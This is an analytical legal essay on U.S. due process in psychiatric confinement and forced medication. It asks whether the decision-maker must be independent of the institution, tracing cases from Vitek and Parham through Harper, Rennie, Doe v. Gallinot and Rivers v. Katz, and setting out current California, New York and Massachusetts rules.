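The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska allowed the "independent decision-maker" on the list to be someone from the prison or hospital administration, rather than requiring a judge or an outsider. It added that the physician or psychologist who had examined or treated the prisoner should not be allowed to vote on the commitment.

This restriction fits the problem the judges had identified, which was a single professional opinion that nobody could question. If the doctor who had formed that opinion also judged the hearing, cross-examination would achieve little, because he would be deciding whether the challenge to his own opinion had succeeded. A colleague might be reluctant to overrule him, but could at least be persuaded to do so.

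The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the use of insiders in one sentence, in which White wrote that it avoided "unnecessary intrusion into either medical or correctional judgments". He neither repeated nor disapproved of the rule against voting by the examining or treating clinician. Jones was defending the order he had won in the district court, while Nebraska objected to any hearing at all. Neither side asked for an outsider, which may be why White said so little.

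### Who helps the prisoner

The majority split over the sixth safeguard. White and Justices Brennan, Marshall and Stevens would have required the state to provide a lawyer for any prisoner who could not afford one. They conceded that this went further than earlier cases, which had not automatically required a lawyer when a state revoked probation or disciplined a prisoner. But the Court had recognized that illiterate and uneducated prisoners need more help than others. White argued that someone the state considers mentally ill probably needs even more.

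Powell agreed that the prisoner needed help, because an inmate was unlikely to have the training to follow psychiatric testimony and imprisonment would cut him off from people who could explain it. But Powell thought due process required only "qualified and independent assistance", which did not have to come from a lawyer. Since the main question was medical, he would normally have preferred a psychiatrist or another mental health professional, though he did not rule out a competent layperson. Whoever helped had to be free to act solely in the prisoner's best interest.

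Five justices agreed that the prisoner must have competent, independent help, but only four, including White, thought it must come from a lawyer. Powell, the fifth, disagreed, and his view controls because White needed his vote to affirm the judgment. White therefore affirmed the district court's order "as modified to conform with" Powell's opinion. A state may still appoint a lawyer.

Powell drew on *Parham*, reasoning that if a doctor without legal training can decide a medical question, an adviser without legal training can help a prisoner with one. The comparison is imperfect because a decision-maker has to understand the evidence and weigh it fairly, while an adviser has to find its weaknesses and press them on the prisoner's behalf. A psychiatrist may spot a careless diagnosis that a lawyer would miss, but a lawyer is more likely to know how to question the doctor who made it.

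### What the dissenters left undecided

The other four justices thought the Court should not have decided the case. Jones had left the Regional Center for the prison's psychiatric ward in May 1977, before the district court ruled. Nebraska later paroled him on condition that he accept treatment at a veterans' hospital in Illinois. He violated his parole, and by the end of 1979 he was back in the general prison population in Nebraska.

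Justice Stewart, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justice Rehnquist, considered the case moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. He thought Jones had no better claim to challenge the statute than thousands of other inmates who might someday face a transfer. Justice Blackmun thought Jones's history did distinguish him from those inmates, but he saw no sign that Nebraska intended to move him again soon and would have dismissed the case as premature. The majority replied that only the district court's order protected Jones from another transfer. Nebraska itself had told the courts there was "a very real expectation" of one if the order were lifted.

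None of the four dissenters said whether prisoners should have hearings. Burger, Rehnquist and Blackmun had been in the *Parham* majority, and Stewart had agreed with its result. So four of the six justices who voted to uphold Georgia's procedure in full never said how they would have treated Nebraska's. Only White and Powell were in the majority in both cases.

### Vitek beside Parham

| | *Parham* (children) | *Vitek* (prisoners) |
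|---|---|---|
| Who asks for confinement | A parent or guardian, or the state for its wards | The state's corrections department |
| Who decides | A staff doctor with authority to refuse the child | An independent decision-maker, who may work for the prison or hospital; the district court barred the examining or treating clinician from voting |
| What kind of hearing | No formal hearing; a medical inquiry that includes an interview with the child | An adversary hearing before the transfer, with notice and written reasons |
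| Who speaks for the person | Nobody appointed for the purpose; the law presumes that parents act in the child's interest | A qualified and independent adviser, who need not be a lawyer |
| What review follows | Periodic review of the need for confinement | No periodic review among the safeguards; state law requires return to prison when treatment is no longer necessary, and a prompt civil commitment case if the state wants to keep the person after the sentence ends |

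Age alone does not explain much of the difference between *Vitek* and *Parham*, the Georgia case, although Jones was an adult and the patients in Georgia were children. *Parham* covered everyone under 18, including teenagers nearly as old as some prisoners. The U.S. Supreme Court had also held, in *In re Gault* (1967), that a state must give a juvenile certain due process protections before sending him to an institution for delinquency, so being a child does not rule out a hearing. Being unable to judge one's own needs does not rule out a hearing either. The prisoner's possible incapacity in *Vitek* was a reason to give him an adviser, while the child's immaturity in *Parham* was a reason to trust the parents.

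Parental consent is a much better explanation, because nobody with a parent's authority to speak for Jones had asked for his transfer. But it does not explain why the Court let the state admit J.R. and its other wards without a prior hearing, since no parent had requested their admission either.

Perhaps the difference is that Nebraska was Jones's adversary, though two points count against this explanation. Nebraska was already holding him as punishment, and a prison may want to be rid of a difficult inmate. Kammerlohr said that transfers were for diagnosis and treatment, but he also relied on the burden a mentally ill man might place on other prisoners. However, the district court found that Nebraska did not use the Regional Center for administrative or correctional purposes. It would also be odd for the majority to let a prison employee decide if the state's motives were their main concern.

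Compelled treatment explains why Jones had a liberty interest, since it helped distinguish the hospital from another prison. It explains less well why he got a hearing and the children did not, because they also had a liberty interest and could also receive unwanted treatment in a Georgia hospital. Burger had described the child's interest as freedom from unnecessary restraint and from a mistaken label, without giving treatment the separate weight it had in *Vitek*. He had also distinguished voluntary admission, in which he thought the state merely provided a diagnosis, from cases in which the state labels someone mentally ill and possibly dangerous.

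The doctors' positions also differed. In Georgia, the deciding doctor worked for the hospital that would receive the child and could refuse admission. In Nebraska, the director who wanted to transfer the prisoner designated the professional who made the finding. The Regional Center could send back a prisoner who no longer needed treatment, but by then he had already lost the liberty the hearing was meant to protect. Jones therefore had nobody like the doctor whose independence Burger relied on in *Parham*. That is a good reason to require a new decision-maker, but it does not show why that person must also hold an adversary hearing.

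### The same medical question, opposite conclusions

In both cases the majority called the question "essentially medical". Burger took this as a reason to avoid a formal hearing, since a judge knows less psychiatry than a doctor. Kammerlohr made a similar argument for Nebraska. He predicted that a hearing would gain nothing, because each side would bring its own psychiatrist and a prison guard or someone similar might end up choosing between them.

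White drew the opposite conclusion. Quoting *Addington v. Texas* (1979), he wrote that the "subtleties and nuances of psychiatric diagnoses" justified adversary hearings. If a diagnosis depends on how a doctor interprets ambiguous facts, someone else must be allowed to question it, because they may find a fact the doctor missed or an interpretation that fits better.

White's argument is stronger on accuracy. A psychiatrist may be the best person to diagnose a patient and still make mistakes that questioning would expose. Burger's point is stronger as an objection to replacing the psychiatrist with a judge, which White did not do. But neither opinion measured how many errors a hearing would catch, and in *Parham* a hearing would also have burdened the family in ways that had no equivalent in Jones's case. The medical nature of the question had a more consistent effect on who could take part.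 In both cases the decision-maker could be someone without legal training, and after Powell's opinion so could the prisoner's adviser.

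## How independent must an inside decision-maker be?

In *Vitek*, Justice White used only one sentence to approve a decision-maker from inside the prison or hospital. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington et al. v. Harper* (1990) contains a much fuller argument about whether such people can be independent. That case was about forcing a prisoner to take drugs, not moving him to a hospital, but the justices drew heavily on *Parham* and *Vitek*.

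### A committee of prison staff

In 1976, Walter Harper went to prison in Washington State for robbery. He took antipsychotic drugs willingly there, and the state paroled him in 1980 on condition that he accept psychiatric treatment. After he assaulted two nurses, the state revoked his parole and sent him to the Special Offender Center, a 144-bed prison for felons with serious mental disorders. In late 1982 he refused to keep taking the drugs, and his psychiatrist asked for permission to give them to him anyway.

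The center had written its policy on refusals partly in response to *Vitek*. Three people heard the case: a psychiatrist, a psychologist and the center's associate superintendent. None of them could be treating or diagnosing the inmate at the time, although they could have done so in the past. They could approve the drugs if they found that he had a mental disorder and, because of it, was gravely disabled or likely to do serious harm. Two votes were enough if one was the psychiatrist's. The inmate had 24 hours' notice, the right to question staff witnesses, and the help of a lay adviser who understood the psychiatric issues. He could appeal to the center's superintendent and then ask a state court to review the decision.

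Washington's own supreme court ruled that only a judge could make this decision. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, found the committee independent enough mainly because its members were not treating Harper and he had not proved that they were biased. The record covered only Harper's own hearings, and Kennedy saw nothing in it to suggest that the institution's interests had affected the result. The trial court had found that Harper received the care a reasonably prudent psychiatrist would have given. Without evidence to the contrary, Kennedy was "not willing to presume" that the staff lacked independence. Harper's lawyers and some outside briefs cited other institutions where staff had allegedly used drugs to control or punish patients. Kennedy answered, as Burger had in *Parham*, that abuse in some places does not prove abuse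 in this one.

He also doubted that an outsider would change much. At an Oregon hospital, an independent doctor approved forced medication in 95% of cases. In Ohio, an independent psychiatrist agreed with the inside reviewer every time. The inside reviewers he cited looked stricter, approving 75% of cases in Ohio and 67% at a Minnesota hospital.

These figures are weaker evidence than Kennedy suggested. In Ohio, the inside reviewer judged whether to medicate the patient, while the outside reviewer's 100% is how often that reviewer agreed with the inside one. An outside reviewer who always agrees with the inside one is neither stricter nor more lenient. The Oregon and Minnesota figures are hard to compare because the two hospitals may have sent their reviewers different kinds of cases.

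### The doctors who changed places

Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, thought the committee's members had two conflicts of interest. They had to review the work of colleagues who regularly reviewed theirs, and as prison staff they had an interest in keeping inmates easy to manage. He wrote that the choice was "between decisionmakers who are biased and those who are not", and that professionals from outside the prison, not only judges, might have been acceptable.

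Harper could cite a striking example of the first conflict from his own file. Dr. Petrich, who was treating him, recommended forced medication on 27 October 1982. On 23 November, a committee of Dr. Loeken, a psychologist named Giles and Assistant Superintendent Stark approved it for seven days. Petrich then replaced Loeken on the committee. On 8 December he, Giles and Stark approved long-term medication, and Petrich continued prescribing the drugs for the following year. When Harper returned to the center in December 1983 after a short transfer, Loeken became his main doctor. Petrich sat on three of the later review committees and voted each time to continue the medication.

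According to Stevens, the policy allowed this because its ban on staff who were treating the patient applied only to the first committee. The state later extended the ban to the long-term committee. Kennedy described the psychiatrist on the second committee as "nontreating", which does not fit the records Stevens cited. He did not discuss the exchange of places.

For the second conflict, Stevens pointed to how the request for medication began. The first recorded suggestion came from a security attendant, in a disciplinary report written after Harper had tried to pull the attendant's hand through a food slot. Five days later Petrich cited the incident when he recommended medication. Petrich also noted that he was adding another drug partly to sedate Harper at night and relieve others of supervising him so closely.

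Stevens thought the question before the committee made this conflict worse. In his view, the doctors in *Parham* and *Vitek* only had to work out what treatment the patient needed. Washington's committee also had to judge how dangerous the inmate was to the institution where its members worked. An inmate who lost could appeal only to the head of that institution before going to court.

Harper's advisers gave him little protection. The first, a nurse practitioner from another prison, asked three questions at his hearing. The next five never spoke at the hearings they attended, and all five apparently worked at the center. One of the five, a social worker, later sat on a committee that renewed Harper's medication.

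Kennedy replied that Stevens had picked isolated passages out of hundreds of pages. The same records described at least 20 serious assaults, which Harper's doctors attributed to his illness. Kennedy's reply is a fair answer to the charge that the doctors drugged Harper for convenience, because the drugs could have made him both healthier and easier to supervise. But it does not answer the complaint about Petrich, because whether a doctor may vote on his own recommendation does not depend on whether the recommendation was good.

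The two justices also disagreed about what Harper had to prove. Kennedy wanted evidence that bias had affected this committee's decision, while Stevens thought it was enough that the committee's structure made bias likely. Kennedy's requirement is hard for a prisoner to meet, because staff rarely write down that they are supporting a colleague, and a prisoner's own file does not show how the committee treats other prisoners.

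### New Jersey's medical directors

A federal trial judge in New Jersey had considered the same problem a decade earlier with far more evidence. John Rennie was on his twelfth stay at Ancora Psychiatric Hospital when he sued to stop the staff from medicating him against his will. In *Rennie v. Klein* (1979), Judge Brotman ruled for a class of patients at five state hospitals.

New Jersey had adopted a procedure for patients who refused medication soon after the suit began. The treating doctor had to explain the drug to the patient, and then the treatment team discussed the refusal. If the patient still refused, the hospital's medical director examined the patient and made the decision. The director also had to review each case weekly and could bring in an outside psychiatrist.

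Brotman accepted that the directors acted in good faith, but he concluded that "institutional pressures" made it impossible for anyone in their position to be independent enough. A director needed the support of staff whose jobs were easier when drugs subdued the patients.

Brotman based this on the cases that never reached a director rather than on how often directors overruled their staff. Marlboro recorded 40 to 50 patients a month as refusing drugs, whereas Greystone, with similar patients, had reported three since the start of the year. He attributed the gap to staff who failed to report refusals. He also found that many patients were too intimidated to refuse, because staff often responded to refusals with forced injections. Greystone's director had for a time let every staff psychiatrist do his reviews. Among the orders that directors reviewed, Trenton's director had rescinded three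 of six and Marlboro's had overruled three of ten, while those at Ancora and Greystone had upheld every one. The numbers are tiny, but they show that some insiders were willing to overrule their staff.

Brotman ordered the state to hire independent psychiatrists, who would make the final decision after a hearing at which an advocate represented the patient. Rennie's lawyers objected even to this, because the psychiatrists would answer to the commissioner who ran the hospitals.

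In *Rennie v. Klein* (1981), eight of nine judges on the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected Brotman's requirement. Judge Weis wrote that staff who had spent weeks or months with a patient had a better basis for judgment than a visiting psychiatrist. He called the point about independence "arguable", but thought the Supreme Court had repeatedly rejected it in similar cases, including *Parham* and *Vitek*. He reasoned that if institutional pressure were enough to disqualify someone, almost no appeal within a government agency would survive.

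Weis added that a director who wanted to escape the pressure could call in an outsider. This is his weakest argument, because a director inclined to support the staff has little reason to invite someone who might disagree. Even if an outside psychiatrist advised against medication, the director only had to respond to the advice in the patient's record.

The court kept part of the injunction. It ordered the hospitals to follow the state's own procedure and left Brotman free to consider other measures if that failed. Judge Gibbons, dissenting, thought it already had. Two hospitals had ignored the procedure for nine months, and he accused the majority of judging it as written, not as practiced.

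In 1982 the Supreme Court vacated the judgment in *Rennie v. Klein* and told the Third Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Youngberg v. Romeo*, its decision on deference to professional judgment. The Third Circuit's lead opinion concluded in 1983 that *Youngberg* did not require a different result.

The best figures in Justice Stevens's *Harper* dissent come from New Jersey. In 1980, review by psychiatrists from outside the state's Department of Human Services led hospitals to stop or reduce 59% of dosages. After the department switched to review by its own staff, the figure fell to 2.5%. Stevens took these numbers from a brief by New Jersey's Department of the Public Advocate, which was not a disinterested source because it had represented Rennie.

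A fall that large is hard to dismiss, but the change of reviewers may not explain all of it. Brotman had predicted that doctors would learn from outside review to order less forced medication. If they did, the inside reviewers who came later would have found fewer doses to cut. Stevens himself warned that institutions adjust their practices to satisfy whoever reviews them, which limits what any approval rate can prove. His warning also applies to the figures Kennedy used.

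Some critics also thought outside review cost too much for the protection it gave patients. *Effect of the Rennie decision on private hospitalization in New Jersey* describes two patients at private hospitals whose cases cost them and their insurers more than $30,000. Its author opposed using independent psychiatrists there and preferred prompt review by a judge. Two cases can show that outside review was sometimes expensive, but not that it usually was or that its decisions were wrong.

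### When the law presumes bias

Courts had developed rules on bias long before they considered hospital doctors as decision-makers. *The Psychiatric Expert as Due Process Decisionmaker* (Berger, 1984) separates two qualities that judges often treat as one. Decision-makers are neutral if they have nothing to gain from the result and no prejudice against a party, and independent if they are protected from outside pressure, such as an employer's. The Supreme Court has been much stricter about neutrality than about independence, particularly where money is involved.

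*Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) set the basic rule that a judge may not have a direct, personal and substantial financial interest in convicting the defendant. During Prohibition, the mayor of an Ohio village tried people for possessing alcohol and received his court fees only if he convicted them. He fined Ed Tumey $100 and earned $12 from the case. Tumey had to show only that the arrangement could tempt an average person in the mayor's position, not that the $12 had influenced the mayor.

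In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the Court extended the rule to money that goes to the decision-maker's institution. Another Ohio mayor had fined a driver for traffic offenses. He kept none of the money, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and his court brought in a large part of the village's income, about half in one year. The Court found the temptation to convict too strong. It also held that the driver's right to a new trial before a different judge did not cure the problem, because he was entitled to a neutral judge from the start.

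Competitors can have a financial interest too. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), only optometrists in business for themselves could serve on Alabama's licensing board. The board tried to revoke the licenses of optometrists who worked for a company, as nearly half of the state's optometrists did. Its members stood to gain customers if it succeeded. The Supreme Court upheld the trial court's finding that this interest disqualified them.

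*Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) shows a limit of the rule on financial interest. Private insurance companies handled claims for part of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, and chose the hearing officers who decided disputes, many of them current or former employees of the companies. The Court found no violation because the federal government paid both the claims and the officers' salaries, so the companies gained nothing when an officer refused a claim. It presumed that the officers were unbiased unless a claimant showed a specific reason to disqualify one.

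A decision-maker with no money at stake may still want to be proved right. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), Iowa had sent two men back to prison based on their parole officers' reports, without a hearing. The Supreme Court required a preliminary finding by someone not directly involved in the case. Another parole officer could make it, but not the one who had reported the violation or recommended revoking parole.

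Berger explains this rule by observing that people who have announced a decision become "psychologically wedded" to it. He thinks it applies to a psychiatrist who diagnosed a patient and then presides over an adversary hearing on that diagnosis. The district court in *Vitek* barred the treating clinician from voting, which fits this reasoning. Berger is less troubled by a doctor whose own examination serves as the hearing, as in *Parham*, because there may be no earlier decision to defend. He thinks even a doctor who had already advised the parents to seek admission would resemble a judge who gives a preliminary ruling and later hears the full case, which the law allows.

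The same body may sometimes investigate and judge a case, despite the rule against prior involvement. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, then planned to hold the hearing on whether to suspend his license. The Court allowed this. It presumed that the board's members were honest and could keep an open mind about what they had learned, unless the doctor showed that the risk of bias was too high in his case.

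*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) shows when an earlier role disqualifies a decision-maker. As Philadelphia's district attorney, Ronald Castille had approved seeking the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost thirty years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, Castille refused to step aside from Williams's case and joined the court's decision to reinstate the death sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge who had a significant, personal part in a critical decision as a prosecutor may not later judge the same case. This rule applied even though Castille's vote had not been decisive.

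The Court trusted prison staff more in *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974). A committee of three Nebraska prison officials, including the associate warden for custody, could punish inmates by taking away time they had earned off their sentences. The Court found no evidence that the committee was likely to act arbitrarily, and held that it was impartial enough. Kennedy relied on this case in *Harper*.

These decisions give a rough checklist, in which "not by itself" means the person affected can still win by proving actual bias or a specific conflict of interest.

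| What is true of the decision-maker | Does it disqualify? | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Is paid more for deciding one way | Yes | *Tumey* |
| Runs the finances of a body that depends heavily on the money at stake | Yes | *Ward* |
| Competes for business with the person being judged | Yes | *Gibson* |
| Made the report or recommendation under review | Yes, for parole | *Morrissey* |
| Made a critical decision in the same case as a prosecutor | Yes | *Williams* |
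| Belongs to a body that also investigated the case | Not by itself | *Withrow* |
| Was chosen by a company that handles the claims but does not pay them | Not by itself | *Schweiker* |
| Works for the confining institution | Not by itself | *Wolff*, *Vitek*, *Harper* |
| Treated the patient in the past | Not by itself | *Harper* |
| Is treating the patient now | Unsettled; the Court relied on a ban in *Harper* without saying that every state needs one | *Harper* |

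### Loyalty to colleagues and employer

A patient who objects only that the decision-maker works for the hospital or prison will therefore lose under the federal Constitution. A state may still require an outsider.

The main criticism of this rule is that a salary is only part of what ties people to an institution. Colleagues also depend on each other's goodwill. In a brief that Stevens quoted, the American Psychological Association imagined one doctor telling another, "If you support my orders, I'll support yours". The association also complained that Harper's reviewers had voted for more medication every time. Loyalty among colleagues could explain that record, but so could the patient remaining seriously ill.

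The rule is also hard to reconcile with *Ward*. The mayor of Monroeville gained nothing personally from the fines, but his responsibility for the village's budget disqualified him. The associate superintendent in *Harper* helped run a prison that was easier to run when violent inmates were sedated. A quiet ward may matter more to the people who work there than the budget does, even if, as a defender of *Harper* could argue, it is a vaguer interest than a village's measurable income and one that the inmates share. The *Harper* majority also counted the possibility of later court review in the procedure's favor, although in *Ward* a later hearing before a different judge did not excuse the first one.

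Petrich's vote is even harder to defend. If a parole officer may not make even a preliminary finding on his own recommendation, it is hard to see why a psychiatrist may approve months of forced medication that he himself recommended. Kennedy also wrote the *Williams* opinion, in which he considered whether an average judge in Castille's position was likely to be neutral and required no proof of actual bias. That is much closer to Stevens's approach in *Harper* than to Kennedy's own. However, *Williams* concerned a prosecutor who became a judge, and it did not overrule the cases on hospital and prison staff.

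Berger, writing six years before *Harper*, took a middle position. He thought the need for an outside decision-maker should depend on what the institution stands to gain from the particular decision. He saw little reason to suspect hospitals of wanting more patients when states were emptying them, though a hospital that did want more might need an outsider to decide admissions. Forced medication worried him more because it affects the staff's safety and working conditions. Even so, he considered the danger perhaps too speculative to exclude treating psychiatrists, and he concluded that psychiatrists in general meet the law's existing tests of neutrality and independence. He had greater doubts about the outlook that comes with their training, which the law does not treat as bias.

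Berger's approach would separate cases that the Supreme Court has tended to group together. A salaried doctor at a crowded public hospital has little to gain from admitting another child. If the same doctor received a bonus for each admission, *Tumey* would be a strong argument against letting him decide. If he managed the budget of a public hospital that depended on filling its beds, he would be in much the same position as the mayor of Monroeville.

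Loyalty to colleagues is harder to prove than a financial incentive such as a bonus. The most useful evidence would cover many patients and show who reviewed whose decisions, how often reviewers disagreed with the treating doctor, and whether outsiders decided similar cases differently. Harper had no such evidence, and Kennedy counted that against him. Rennie's lawyers had some of this evidence, from several hospitals, and it persuaded the trial judge. The appeals court still treated the Supreme Court's approval of inside decision-makers as a sufficient answer to that evidence.

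## When must a court or tribunal decide instead of a clinician?

For adults, whether a court or tribunal must decide depends mostly on how long the confinement has lasted. In an emergency, the law lets someone at the scene confine the person first, and a neutral factfinder reviews the decision afterwards. Often a judge becomes involved only when the hospital wants to keep the patient longer or the patient asks for a judge. States and countries differ on how soon each step happens and whether the patient has to request it.

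In California, a police officer can make the first decision to detain someone. The state's emergency rule, reproduced in the *BHS 5150 Training Manual* (2025), also gives this power to certain hospital staff, mobile crisis teams and other professionals whom the county designates. Any of them may take a person into custody for up to 72 hours if they have probable cause to believe that, because of a mental health disorder, the person is dangerous or "gravely disabled". San Mateo County Health's *LPS Holds Chart* (2025) lists no probable cause hearing during those 72 hours.

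### Fourteen days without a hearing

On 27 February 1975, a man the courts call John Doe went to a hospital in Santa Monica to look for his girlfriend. He owned several apartment buildings and had a master's degree in economics. When a police officer approached him about a badly parked car, he ran. He said he did not want to die and talked about mental telepathy. The officer handcuffed him and drove him to a mental health center, where a psychiatric nurse interviewed him in the police car and found him gravely disabled.

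That term meant that a person could not provide for their own food, clothing or shelter because of a mental disorder. Doe later sued, and in *Doe v. Gallinot* (1979), Judge Ferguson of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found that nobody had looked into any of the three. Doe was wearing ordinary clothes and had $20 in his wallet. He rented out apartments and lived in a furnished one with food in it.

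Camarillo State Hospital held Doe for about 120 hours, because weekends did not then count toward the 72-hour limit. On 4 March, a staff doctor certified him for up to 14 more days, which California allowed without a hearing. The hospital had to tell him that he could petition for habeas corpus, and a hearing was supposed to follow within two days of the petition. Doe asked for a hearing. On 7 March the court postponed it so that he could hire a lawyer, and his public defender asked the hospital not to sedate him before the new date. The hospital gave him four doses of an antipsychotic drug the day before he returned to court. On 11 March the judge ordered his release.

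Ferguson objected that the patient had to start the review. A patient who did nothing could spend 17 days in the hospital before anyone outside it considered the case. Camarillo's medical director estimated that about a quarter of certified patients did not understand the explanation of their rights, and most patients were on medication when they came to court. Ferguson thought it inconceivable that the police could hold a criminal suspect that long without a hearing just because the suspect had not requested one. He noted that even a film censor has to go to court himself rather than wait for the distributor to sue.

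Camarillo's figures support him. In 1975, 35% of certified patients asked for review and 6% won release. In 1976, 80% asked and 12% won. About one in six of those who asked succeeded in each year. If nearly all the patients who would not have asked in 1975 had belonged in the hospital, the success rate should have fallen sharply in 1976. The comparison is rough, because the patients or the judges may have changed between the two years. A release also does not prove that the original certification was wrong, since a patient can improve in a week.

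Ferguson ordered a hearing after the first 72 hours, and no later than the seventh day. The state would have to prove only probable cause, not its whole case. Some other federal courts had set limits of between 48 hours and seven days, while others had accepted delays of 10, 20 and 45 days. The U.S. Supreme Court had affirmed the 45-day ruling in 1973, but Ferguson gave that affirmance little weight because it came before *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, in which the Court limited the confinement of people who are not dangerous.

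### Who may hold the hearing

California's mental health officials appealed, arguing that time psychiatrists spent testifying was lost to treatment. Chief Justice Burger had accepted a similar argument in *Parham*. Judge Nelson rejected the officials' argument in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Gallinot* (1981) because Ferguson had not prescribed a particular form of hearing, so the time required was still guesswork. The officials also argued that habeas corpus protected patients well. She replied that the more accurate habeas hearings were, the less sense it made to reserve them for patients who were able to ask.

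Ferguson and Nelson agreed that the factfinder did not have to be a judge. Ferguson had required someone "independent of the mental hospital", but Nelson, citing *Parham* and *Vitek*, wrote that a decision-maker within the institution would often be enough.

The case then went back to the trial court, which set out in January 1982 who could decide. According to Berger, the list included:

- a judicial officer;
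- an administrative law judge;
- a commissioner or referee whom a court had appointed;
- a medical doctor;
- a licensed clinical social worker with at least 10 years' experience in mental health.

Berger wondered how clinical psychologists had been left off. Whoever held the hearing had to give the patient written reasons and the same procedural rights as in a habeas corpus case. A doctor could therefore decide, but not simply by examining the patient, as *Parham* allowed.

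California's current rules go further than Nelson required. The California Welfare and Institutions Code's *Conduct of certification review hearing* adds psychologists, nurses, lawyers and certified law students to those who may serve as hearing officers, but excludes employees of the county's mental health program and of any facility the county has designated for 72-hour holds. The county's mental health director, its public defender and a government lawyer must unanimously approve the list of eligible officers, so the public defender's office, which often represents patients, has a veto. The code's *WIC § 5256* also requires a lawyer or patients' rights advocate to meet the patient before the hearing to help prepare.

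The ban on employees serving as hearing officers does not remove every tie to the hospital. Riverside University Health System says the county vets its hearing officers, but they contract with the facility. A contractor who can lose work by releasing too many patients is not much more independent than an employee, so it matters who can end the contract.

Humboldt County's *Hearings at Sempervirens* explains that patients can still choose to have a superior court judge hear their case, by video link, if they petition for habeas corpus. A judge also decides whether to impose a conservatorship, which can keep a gravely disabled person under someone else's control for a year.

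### Two certificates in New York

New York lets doctors decide alone for much longer. Under section 9.27 of its Mental Hygiene Law, a hospital may admit an unwilling adult if someone, often a relative, applies and two doctors who have examined the person sign certificates. A third doctor, from the hospital's psychiatric staff, must confirm that the patient needs to be there. The hospital may then keep the patient for up to 60 days.

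A judge hears the case earlier if the patient, a relative, a friend or the state's Mental Hygiene Legal Service requests a hearing, which must take place within five days of the court receiving the request. Otherwise, the hospital must apply to a court before the 60 days end if it wants to keep the patient. The judge's order can come after the 60 days end. Mark Rivers, whose case on forced medication appears below, entered a state hospital under section 9.27 on about 20 March 1984, and the court order to keep him there came 12 weeks later, on 13 June.

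Ferguson's objection to making patients ask for review seems to apply even more strongly to New York's system. Yet the federal appeals court that covers New York upheld that system in *Project Release v. Prevost* (1983). Unlike California in 1975, New York has a legal service outside the hospitals that can request a hearing for a patient who cannot. How well this works depends heavily on whether the service's lawyers reach the patients who need them.

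### Older children in California

A state court can also require more than the federal minimum under its state's constitution. In the California Supreme Court case *In re Roger S.*, a 14-year-old boy challenged his admission to Napa State Hospital, which his mother had applied for. The hospital diagnosed latent schizophrenia, partly because his history included reports that he had threatened to kill himself and to jump off a roof. Roger denied making any threats. A doctor who had evaluated him elsewhere before his admission thought he was "clearly not psychotic", and the state conceded that he was no longer benefiting from being in the hospital.

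The majority held that a parent cannot waive the due process rights of a child aged 14 or over. It chose that age because California already presumed children of 14 competent to accept responsibility for crimes. Before admission, such a child was entitled to notice, a lawyer, an adversary hearing and a neutral factfinder, who did not have to be a judge. The majority believed that due process requires a judge when the state commits an adult. But an administrative hearing could be enough here because the request came from a parent, who already had the right to control much of the child's life.

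Justice Clark, whose dissent Burger later quoted in *Parham*, would have accepted the hospital's own staff as factfinders. When the majority pointed to the conflicting diagnoses, Clark answered that judges often disagree too, and nobody concludes that they are incompetent. That is a fair defense of psychiatrists, but part of the dispute was about what Roger had done. A witness might be able to settle whether a boy threatened to jump off a roof even when a psychiatric interview might not.

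The decision rested on the federal and California constitutions. Two years later, *Parham* undercut the federal basis, but the California basis remained. Under San Mateo County Health's *Roger S. Procedures*, a minor can give up the hearing only after advice from a lawyer. The procedure covers only publicly funded inpatient care, so it gives no hearing to a child whose parents pay privately.

### Forced medication

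Some state courts require a judge to approve forced medication even after a judge has approved the confinement. The New York Court of Appeals did so in *Rivers v. Katz* (1986), where Rivers and two other patients had refused antipsychotic drugs. State rules let patients appeal to the head of the service, then the hospital's director and finally a regional director. All three lost their appeals, and the hospital medicated them.

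The court rejected the state's argument that a judge who orders someone to stay in a hospital has already found that person unable to make treatment decisions. Mental illness often impairs some abilities and leaves others intact, and a patient is not incompetent just because he disagrees with a psychiatrist about whether a drug is worth its risks. Those risks included tardive dyskinesia, an irreversible disorder that causes involuntary movements, and doctors could not predict who would develop it.

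The court held that deciding whether a patient has the capacity to refuse treatment is "uniquely a judicial, not a medical function". After the internal appeals, the patient must have a new hearing before a judge, with a lawyer. The state must prove incapacity by clear and convincing evidence. It must then prove that the proposed treatment is narrowly tailored to the patient's interests, considering its benefits, its side effects and any less intrusive alternatives. The hospital may medicate a dangerous patient without this hearing, but only until the emergency ends.

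Berger had warned two years earlier that calling a decision "medical" is only shorthand for saying a doctor should make it. The same is true of calling it "judicial". A better reason for involving a judge is that a psychiatrist who believes in a drug may find it hard to see how a reasonable person could refuse it.

Massachusetts went further after years of federal litigation. Rubie Rogers and six other patients sued officials and staff of Boston State Hospital in April 1975. In *Mills v. Rogers* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back so that the lower court could first consider how far state law protected the patients. In *Rogers v. Commissioner of the Department of Mental Health* (1983), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that only a judge can find a patient incompetent, and that a judge must then decide what the patient would have chosen if competent. This standard,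 called substituted judgment, differs from asking what is best for the patient, because a judge may conclude that the patient would have refused a drug that would help.

The American Psychiatric Association and its Massachusetts counterpart proposed letting a qualified physician make the substituted judgment at the hospital, which they thought would be more flexible and less adversarial. The court answered that the question required no medical expertise, although a judge should hear medical advice. It also thought that the interests of doctors who had to keep order in a hospital conflicted with those of patients who did not want the drugs.

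The second reason is stronger than the first. A judge who has just met a patient is not obviously better at working out what she would want than a doctor who has treated her for months, but the judge, unlike the doctor, is not responsible for running the ward.

Massachusetts doctors may still medicate a patient without permission to prevent "immediate, substantial, and irreversible deterioration", but they must go to court if they expect to continue against the patient's will. The mental health organization MAMH explains that the rule also covers people living in the community, and that even a guardian needs specific court authorization to consent to these drugs. Courts must review the orders at least once a year, according to the Massachusetts Probate and Family Court's *Guide to Rogers Guardianship*.

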